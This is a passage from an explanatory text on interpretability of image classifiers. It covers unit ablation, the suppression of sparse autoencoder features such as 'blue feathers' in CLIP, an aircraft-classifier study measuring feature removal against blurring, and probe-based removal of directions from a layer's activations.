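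A unit that looks specialised need not be important. In 2018, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated units in image classifiers and found that a unit's preference for one class was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it. In 2020, Bau, Zhu and colleagues chose units in a scene-recognition network by the damage that removing them caused. Removing a small group of these units harmed recognition of one type of scene far more than overall accuracy. The two results are compatible because how selectively a unit responds is a different property from how much the network's decision depends on it. If a channel's top photographs all show Blue Jays, the channel responds selectively, but only ablation can show whether the decision depends on it.

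Ablating one unit at a time can miss a feature that several units carry. Suppose channels A and B both respond to blue, and a later layer combines them into Blue Jay's lead over the closest rival species:

lead = 3 × (1 − max(0, 1 − A − B))

If both channels respond at 1, the lead is 3. Removing either A or B alone leaves it at 3, but removing both reduces it to 0. A researcher who tested each channel separately would conclude that the network doesn't use blue, even though the decision depends on it entirely.

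Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's importance. A channel whose response stays between 4.9 and 5.1 for every photograph carries almost no information about the bird, but setting it to zero changes the score by about five times its weight. Replacing the channel's value with its average over many photographs avoids most of this problem. Ablating random channels of similar strength shows how much damage disturbing the layer causes by itself.

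### Suppressing "blue feathers" in a Blue Jay

If a layer represents colour as a mixture of many units, there is no single channel to remove. Stevens and colleagues therefore edited a sparse feature, which came from a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs. They kept CLIP's weights frozen and trained a linear classifier on top of it, which identified the 200 bird species in CUB with 79.9% accuracy.

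In their interactive tool, a user selects patches on the jay's wing and sees the most active features there, each with ImageNet photographs that excite it. One of these features responded to blue feathers. The edit then takes five steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network up to layer 11 of 12, and take the activations h of each patch.
2. Encode h into sparse features z, decode them into the reconstruction ĥ, and store the error e = h − ĥ.
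3. Lower the activation of "blue feathers" and decode again, which gives ĥ′.
4. Add the stored error back, so that h′ = ĥ′ + e.
5. Run the rest of the network on h′ and compare the predicted species with the original one.

Adding back the stored error ensures that the edit removes only the feature's contribution. Suppose one entry of h is 3.0, the reconstruction gives 2.8, and "blue feathers" contributes 2.0 of that. Removing the feature leaves 0.8, and adding back the error of 0.2 gives 1.0, so the entry has fallen by exactly 2.0. Without the error term it would have fallen by 2.2, with the extra 0.2 coming from the reconstruction error rather than the feature. But the error can contain some information about colour that the sparse autoencoder failed to capture, and this information survives the edit.

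After the edit, the prediction changed from Blue Jay to Clark's Nutcracker, a grey bird of the same family. Stevens and colleagues give three more examples with birds:

| Bird in the photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Jay | Blue feathers | Clark's Nutcracker |
| Tropical Kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray Kingbird |
| Canada Warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's Warbler |
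| Purple Finch | Red feathers | Field Sparrow |

All four new predictions are species that lack the suppressed marking. Random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce that result four times, so this is good evidence that the network uses the marking to classify these photographs. It is much better evidence than a heat map of the wing.

The claim about the attribute is less certain. ImageNet has a category for jays, so the feature might respond to jays and not to blue feathers in general. Suppressing a jay feature would also lower the score for Blue Jay, and the runner-up could easily be another member of the crow family. Suppressing the same feature in photographs of other species would help distinguish the two explanations. If it represents blue feathers, the scores for Indigo Buntings should fall too, while those for Cardinals should hardly change.

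The experiment suggests that the network did not learn plumage colour from the bird photographs in CUB. The feature was already in CLIP. Only the linear classifier learned from CUB, and that training connected the feature to the names of species.

### How far the score moves

A changed label depends on how close the decision was, as well as on the feature. Take a simplified case with a linear classifier directly after the edited layer. Blue Jay leads Clark's Nutcracker by 1.5 points, "blue feathers" is active at 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the lead. Removing the feature gives

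1.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −0.5

so the prediction changes to Clark's Nutcracker. Removing only part of the feature would show where the change happens:

| Activation of "blue feathers" | Lead for Blue Jay |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 |

In a clearer photograph, where Blue Jay leads by 3 points, removing the same feature would again reduce the lead by 2 points but leave the label unchanged. The lead is therefore a better measure than the label, as it is with altered photographs. In the experiment with CLIP, another transformer layer lies between the edit and the classifier, so the effect may not be exactly proportional to the activation.

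The four birds are chosen examples, so they don't show how often such an edit works, how far the lead usually falls, or what happens when someone suppresses a different, equally active feature. Stevens and colleagues call their demonstrations qualitative and note that finding features worth editing still takes manual exploration.

*Module contrib.semseg*, a guide to their code, describes a more systematic test on a different task, in which a classifier labels each region of a scene. The program automatically finds sparse features for each type of region, suppresses them and records the classifier's performance before and after. The same procedure for plumage would use every photograph of every blue species in CUB.

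### Eight features in an aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to such a measurement, using aircraft instead of birds. Sharma fine-tuned a ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, from ImageNet weights to tell 70 families of aircraft apart, which it did with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on the activations of the network's last stage, which form a grid of 7 by 7 positions.

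Sharma chose eight easily recognised sparse features, such as passenger windows, landing gear and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 patches in the test photographs that activated it most strongly, giving 400 cases. Sharma blurred each patch in the photograph, or the block of 3 by 3 patches around it, and also tested setting the feature to zero inside the network, either at that position or everywhere. Random patches and random features served as controls.

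The table gives averages over the eight features. The lead is the correct family's score minus its closest rival's. Sharma decoded the edited features without adding the reconstruction error back, but subtracted the effect of reconstruction alone, which serves the same purpose.

| Change | Fall in the correct score | Fall in the lead | Predictions changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur the patch | 0.478 | 0.623 | 1.5 |
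| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.5 |
| Blur the 3 by 3 block | 4.503 | 4.909 | 22.0 |
| Blur a random 3 by 3 block | 1.074 | 1.106 | 4.5 |
| Remove the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Remove a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0 |

The network clearly relies on the regions, since blurring them did about four times as much damage as blurring random ones. It relies far less on the features. Removing one everywhere reduced the lead by only about a tenth of a point and never changed a prediction, even in the photographs where the feature was strongest.

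The contrast is sharpest for a feature that responds mostly to flap track fairings, the streamlined covers under an airliner's wings. Blurring the block around them changed 54% of the predictions, but removing the feature everywhere lowered the correct score by only 0.012. A heat map would rightly have marked the area as important, and a reader could have named the feature from its top photographs. From the two together, the reader would have wrongly concluded that the network depends on this feature to identify the aircraft.

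Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over several features and positions, so that removing one feature understates the importance of what it represents. This is plausible, because blurring a block removes the fairings, the wing edge and everything else in it at once. But the numbers would be the same if the network ignored the fairings and used something next to them. Removing whole groups of related features, which Sharma suggests for future work, would help to decide between the two explanations.

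The sparse autoencoder might also have divided the activations in a way that doesn't match the network's own features. It accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the test activations, but Korznikov and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder can account for most of the variance and still miss most of the true features.

The random features are a weak control. In a dictionary of 8,192 sparse features, one picked at random may well be inactive in a given photograph, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. That would explain the average fall of 0.000. A fairer control would be another feature about as active in the same photograph. For the Blue Jay, that could be a feature for the branch or the bird's crest.

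Three of the eight features had top patches from a single family of aircraft, such as the Boeing 747. The 747 feature had the largest effect, lowering the lead by 0.352. It may represent wings and engines, as its patches suggest, or only the 747. The same doubt applies to blue feathers and Blue Jays.

### Measuring edits across many features

The effect of an edit varies so much between features that a few examples can mislead. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) introduces measures of how precisely changing a feature alters the network's output, and finds that 10% to 15% of neurons and sparse features can be steered. A sparse autoencoder has many more features than the layer has neurons, so it still provides thousands more that can be steered. But a striking edit such as the Blue Jay's may come from the steerable minority, so a paper that shows one should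 also report how many features its researchers tried.

*SALVE* (2025) makes the edit permanent by changing the network's weights, using sparse features to decide which ones. It can strengthen or weaken a feature's influence by degrees. This resembles lowering "blue feathers" step by step until the lead disappears, but the change applies to every photograph, which makes side effects easy to measure. If weakening "blue feathers" also makes the network confuse sparrows, the feature represented more than colour.

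The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, examined about 6,600 sparse features across all the layers of vision transformers and saw them develop from simple patterns to meaningful content. By a late layer, the network may already have combined blue, crest and wing bars into a feature for Blue Jays. Removing a separate blue feature there would then not affect the decision, even if the decision had depended on colour earlier. Repeating the edit at several layers would guard against missing that dependence.

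A probe can help when the colour is spread over many units or features. Its weights define a direction in the layer's activations, and a researcher can remove everything that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u − m) × u

Here u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, h · u measures how far the activations extend along u, and m is the average of h · u over all photographs. The researcher then trains a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe can still predict the colour, the layer also held colour information in other directions, and the researcher removes those in turn. Without this check, the species score could be unchanged only because some colour information remained.

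If no new probe can detect the colour and the species scores stay the same, the decision probably doesn't depend on colour in any form a simple probe can detect at that layer. If the scores fall, the cause could still be something that occurs with the colour, because a direction that separates blue birds from the rest also helps to separate Blue Jays from the rest. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much of the fall comes from the disturbance alone. Removing directions for the coin-toss labels is a stricter control, because these also separate groups of species but have no connection with colour.
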